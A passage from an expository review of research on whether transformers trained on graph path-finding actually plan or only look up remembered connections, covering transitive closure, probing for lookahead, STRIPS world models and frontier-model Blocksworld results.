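In the large star graphs, models that saw the edges only in the forward direction struggled to find paths from the centre, and models that saw only reversed edges failed too. ALPINE's text shows each edge in one direction. But reverse edges aren't always necessary. A small transformer formed a map of a tiny graph from forward edges alone, and Khona and colleagues reported distance-like embeddings on a 200-node DAG without reverse edges.

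An experiment could test this by adding reversed edges to an ALPINE text, marked with a special token so that the model doesn't treat them as legal moves. If accuracy on degree-2 pairs rose, then giving edges in only one direction would be part of the problem. If it didn't, the shape of the graph would be a more likely cause, since a star has only one route to each node and a random DAG has many.

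Noroozizadeh and colleagues made the graphs somewhat harder by letting every node branch into two, so the model has to make a choice at each step. Accuracy was still above chance, but much lower when the test paths lay in branches that contained no training paths. They say it's unclear how far the result extends to other graphs.

### Small embeddings, depth and longer training

A model with a small embedding can't set every entry of a large table independently, which might force it to learn a more general pattern. The evidence for this is weak. Noroozizadeh and colleagues estimate that a layer with about 400 dimensions can store about 400², or 160,000, separate associations. That is enough to store the edges of their large graphs, but their models still formed a map.

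A transformer doesn't need to generalise to keep its embeddings small, either. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on random facts, where each relation assigns every subject a different attribute. They prove that the embedding dimension needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of items. Each subject's embedding is a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and the feed-forward layer selects the one relevant to the question. When the researchers swapped in embeddings for a new set of facts, the same feed-forward layer could select the right attributes without further training.

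Random facts have no missing entries to infer, so a model can store facts compactly in its embeddings without any transitive reasoning. This agrees with the results on degree-2 pairs, where a larger embedding didn't help next-token models.

Additional layers could in principle compute a missing connection when the model needs it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a model with k ≥ 3 layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 513 for twelve. Ye and colleagues found that additional layers give a similar exponential benefit for deciding whether two nodes are connected.

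In both cases, the graph is part of the input, so every layer can read the edges through attention. When the edges are stored in the weights instead, a later layer can look up a second edge only if its own weights also store that edge or the embeddings carry the information forward. ALPINE's six-layer models were at most slightly better than its one-layer models. The small networks that formed maps had only one layer between their input and output embeddings, so a network doesn't need depth to form a map.

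The evidence for longer training is stronger, at least for models that can change their embeddings, since a map takes longer to form than a lookup table. On the large star graphs, accuracy began to improve after about two thousand passes through the training data. Training that stops as soon as the model has memorised the edges could therefore end before accuracy improves.

But in the reinforcement learning study by Wang and colleagues, longer supervised training lowered accuracy on unseen pairs. Tracking the weights for unobserved connections through a much longer training run, with several initialization scales and learning rates, would show whether path-finding models eventually form a map.

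## Planning or remembered connections

A transformer that writes a valid path may have recalled it from the training text, chosen each step by looking up the current node and the target in stored tables, or inferred a connection that no training path contains. Whether the model plans depends on which of these it does and which of them count as planning.

The six-node graph with edges 1→2, 2→3, 2→6, 3→4 and 4→5 has an example of each. The training text contains "3 5 3 4 5", so a model can answer the prompt "3 5" by recall. If the text also contains "1 5 1 2 3 4 5", the prompt "2 5" still doesn't occur, but nodes 3, 4 and 5 all have observed entries for target 5, so the stored tables lead from 2 to 5. Without that added sequence, the tables don't support a move from 2 to 3, and the model has to infer that 3 leads to 5.

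Next-token models solve most held-out pairs of degree 0 and 1, so recall alone can't explain the results. It is harder to determine whether the models do more than look up remembered connections.

### Where the planning happens

With a complete reachability table, choosing a step takes one lookup in each table, however far away the target is. Similarly, a driver can follow road signs to a distant city without a map, because the people who put up the signs had already worked out which road leads there from each junction.

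For a path-finding model, the equivalent of putting up the signs is filling the reachability table. The finished table is called the transitive closure of the graph, and one way to compute it is to repeat a single rule: if node k has an edge to node u, and u has an entry for target t, then give k an entry for t as well. One pass applies this rule to every edge and every target. Starting from the observed entries of the original seven sequences, the passes add these nodes:

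| target | observed entries | added in pass 1 | added in pass 2 | added in pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 1 | – | – |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | – |

The first pass raises the number of entries from 7 to 12. One new entry is node 3 under target 5, which follows from the edge 3→4 and the observed entry for node 4. At node 2, the choice is now node 3 rather than node 6, because node 6 gets no entry under target 5. After three passes, the table has 17 of the 18 true entries, missing only node 1's entry for itself, which no path needs.

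The degree of a pair is the number of rounds of inference that separate it from the training text. The first pass adds exactly the pairs of degree 1, the second adds those of degree 2, and later passes add the rest. To make its first move, a model needs only an entry for a neighbour of the source, which appears one pass earlier, so it can start on pairs of degree 1 without any inference.

A model could carry out these rounds during training and store the finished entries in its weights. It could also carry them out in its layers just before it writes a move, or in text it writes before the path. Q-learning does this during training, since its backward updates work much like the rule above.

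### Whether lookup counts as planning

On one reading, next-token models have only memorised which nodes are connected. They can produce long paths, but they choose each move using two lookups and never need to represent the route ahead. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an incomplete ability to reason about future steps and contrast it with human intelligence.

Suppose the six-node graph gains an edge 6→5, and the training text gains the sequence "6 5 6 5". Node 6 can now reach 5, so a model that works out connections would accept a move from 2 to 6 when the target is 5. But no training path to 5 moves to 6, so next-token training still never raises W^V(5, 6). The simplified model learns the new edge but not that moving to 6 can lead to 5.

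One reply is that following a table is already goal-directed. With the right entries, a model at node 2 moves to 3 if the target is 5 and to 6 if the target is 6. It can do this for source-target pairs it has never seen by combining what it learned about edges with what it learned about targets. Similarly, a driver who follows signs can reach a city from a junction where she has never started before. Wang and colleagues make a similar point in the model's favour when they compare its choice of the next step to an algorithm that a person might design for the task.

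Planning and remembered connections can both be true descriptions of the same weights. They predict different results when an entry is missing, and in those cases the accuracy figures favour remembered connections, at least for next-token training on random graphs. Small transformers' near-perfect Blocksworld scores and preference for short paths don't help to decide between the two, because a model can score well and prefer short paths without comparing routes.

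Path-finding also leaves out steps with several preconditions, which planning usually involves. A step in a proof, for example, may need two lemmas. Wang and colleagues propose extending their work to hyper-graphs, which can represent such steps.

### Learning the rules of a world without planning in it

Classical planning, an older branch of AI research, handles preconditions with two separate parts. A model of the world describes what each action does, and a program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. STRIPS, a standard format for the model, lists the facts that must be true before each action, the facts the action makes true and the facts it makes false. To stack block A on block B, for instance, the robot hand must be holding A, and B must have nothing on top.

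A STRIPS model needs only 128 actions to describe every move between the 394,353 possible arrangements of eight blocks into stacks. But in the path-finding version of Blocksworld, each arrangement is a separate token. Wang and colleagues write in their study of reinforcement learning that this kind of abstraction keeps the problem equally difficult. That seems doubtful, because the tokens don't show that moving a block works the same way in many arrangements, so the model has to learn each case from separate examples.

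In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) tested whether transformers can learn STRIPS rules from action sequences. The training sequences contain both possible and impossible actions, and the model predicts whether each action is possible after the ones before it. They treat this as a form of next-token prediction, since an action can come next exactly when it is possible. However, the labels give the model more information than ordinary text does, because they mark the impossible actions. Extra actions at the start of each sequence list the facts true in the initial state, and others at the end test which facts are true in the final state.

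The researchers asked the trained model which facts were true at each point in the training sequences. They used the changes in these facts to derive every action's preconditions and effects, then gave these rules to an existing planner. In Blocksworld with eight blocks, the planner solved every test problem using rules taken from standard transformers, including problems with new initial states and goals.

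The standard transformers performed poorly on longer sequences. Training sequences had up to 50 actions, not counting the extra ones, and test sequences had up to 200. Two standard designs were correct on every action in 24% and 36% of the test sequences. When the researchers derived the rules from these longer sequences, the planner solved no problems. A transformer with stick-breaking attention, which favours the most recent relevant action, got 99.8% of the long sequences right, and its rules worked in both cases.

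So a transformer can learn accurately what each action does without learning to plan. In terms of the path-finding task, the network supplied the edges and a separate program searched them.

### Signs of looking ahead

A model that works out its route first needs information about later nodes when it chooses the next one, but a model that follows a complete table does not. Researchers can therefore look for traces of later steps in a model's hidden states (the vectors its layers compute) before it produces any output.

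Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied transformers with the architecture of GPT-3 Small. They compressed the hidden states for the whole prompt into a single code, and compressed the state from which the model predicts each later token into its own code. They then calculated the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

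The result depended on the task. When the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt code's information about upcoming tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In path-finding, where the prompt listed the edges of a new graph, the information stayed high for later nodes. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the code contained more information about the second than the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. But the second node is next to the goal, so a model could find it by looking up one edge, without working out the rest of the path.

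They also built graphs with two correct paths and one decoy that shared no nodes with them. When the model wrote one correct path, they measured how much information its prompt code carried about the other correct path compared with the decoy:

| training | information ratio, short paths | accuracy, short paths | information ratio, long paths | accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next-token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
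| multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models encoded more about a correct path they didn't use than about an irrelevant one. This is some evidence that next-token training can teach models to look ahead when the graph is in the prompt. Multi-token training gave much higher accuracy on long paths, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two objectives across their tests.

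Mutual information doesn't show that the model uses what it encodes. The researchers treat it as a basis for comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning. A stronger test would be to change the encoded information and check whether the first move changes too.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

One of the most important differences between large language models and these small transformers is where the connections are. In the fixed-graph task, the weights hold every edge, but a person who asks a large language model to plan usually describes the problem in the prompt.

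*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared how well existing language models chain together facts given in the prompt and facts stored in their weights, without letting them write out their reasoning. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database. A two-step question might ask for the birth year of a film's director. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered every two-step question correctly. When the models had to rely on their weights, they answered only 37 to 64% of two-step questions correctly, even though they could answer each single step. They answered at most 12% correctly when the questions had four or more steps.

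Much larger models also seem to fail to join stored connections, at least when they answer directly. The cause may be different, since these questions ask for a single answer, while the path-finding models write out every node along the path.

Models sometimes fail to combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt. In a second test, Detkov and colleagues listed the edges of a random graph with 50 to 60 nodes. The same models could name a neighbour of a given node 99 to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two edges away only 9 to 40% of the time. The two-edge task is harder than following a chain of facts because each node has several edges to choose from and the answer must not be a neighbour of the starting node.

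### Blocksworld and written reasoning

The strongest planning results come from models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. PlanBench, a common set of planning tests for language models, has Blocksworld tasks with at most five blocks, each solvable in 16 steps or fewer. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder tasks, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains and checked every plan with a program. They also made a version of each task with random strings in place of all meaningful names.

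The next table gives the number of tasks solved. Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner, won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| system | Blocksworld (of 45) | Blocksworld, random names | all domains (of 360) | all domains, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
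| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 | 234 | 234 |

Given these results, the older claim that language models can't plan no longer holds in general. The models also can't be relying on a stored table of arrangements, because ten blocks already have about 59 million arrangements and hundreds of blocks have far more than any model could store. They must be following some procedure.

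Familiarity with the tasks explains only part of the success. When the names were random, Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only one to four fewer tasks than with the ordinary names.

The procedure for Blocksworld can be simple. Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Carrying this out correctly over hundreds of moves is difficult, but the model doesn't have to search for moves that avoid dead ends, because any arrangement can be reached from any other.

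Results in domains with dead ends are mixed. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make a puzzle unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Spanner, where a worker can't go back for tools left behind, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 30.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) compares Blocksworld to a series of searches on star-shaped graphs. The comparison fits best when the model must find the shortest plan. If any valid plan will do, a wrong move in Blocksworld only delays the solution, while a wrong first step in a star graph leads down an arm that never reaches the target.

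Written reasoning can be very long. On tasks with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a separate set of Blocksworld puzzles. GPT-4.1, which wrote out some steps but isn't a reasoning model, solved 92% of the ordinary puzzles and 18% of the puzzles with unfamiliar names. The reasoning model QwQ-32B did well on both, and its successful answers to the puzzles with unfamiliar names typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

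These planning studies don't test whether a model can combine connections stored only in its weights. Corrêa and colleagues put the rules, the initial state and the goal in the prompt, and the models could write down every intermediate result. The prompt in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) also includes the full problem, along with an instruction to think step by step.

Written reasoning could still help when the graph is stored in the weights. Given the prompt "2 5", a model could first write the edges it has learned, such as 2→3, 2→6, 3→4 and 4→5, and then begin the path. It could then attend to those edges in the text as it writes the path. The format of Wang and colleagues doesn't allow this, because the first token after the source is already a step in the path. They list written reasoning and backtracking among the extensions they hope to explore.

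### Reinforcement learning, varied data and scale

Corrêa and colleagues think training aimed at reasoning problems probably caused the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. Developers often use reinforcement learning for this, but it may not work the way it does in the path-finding experiments, where training on one graph changes what the model stores about that graph. Developers train a language model on many different problems and reward answers that follow long written reasoning, so it may learn general methods such as checking a step or trying another route. Better planning after such training is therefore not evidence that the model has filled in missing connections in its weights.

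The training data of language models is also much more varied. A text may state a distant connection directly, give the same fact in both directions or work through an argument that joins several facts. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend training data that covers more reachability relationships. Experiments on composing two learned facts suggest that the kind of example matters. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard transformer succeeded only if the second fact came from the set that training had already used in combinations. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that an ordinary eight-layer transformer answered at most 1.2% of questions whose linking entity had never played that role in training.

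Variety in the training data also makes language models harder to interpret. Nobody can reliably list the connections in a training set of trillions of words, so a correct answer may come from a connection that some text stated outright.

Scale alone hasn't removed the difficulty. Detkov and colleagues tested 15 models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on random graphs, and all did much worse at two edges than at one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a two-step question about birth years, which the prompt stated in seven short sentences. The best transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

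Larger models may improve more at joining facts in the prompt than at joining facts they have memorised, given the gap that Detkov and colleagues found between the two. However, the models in these studies also differ in their training data and methods.
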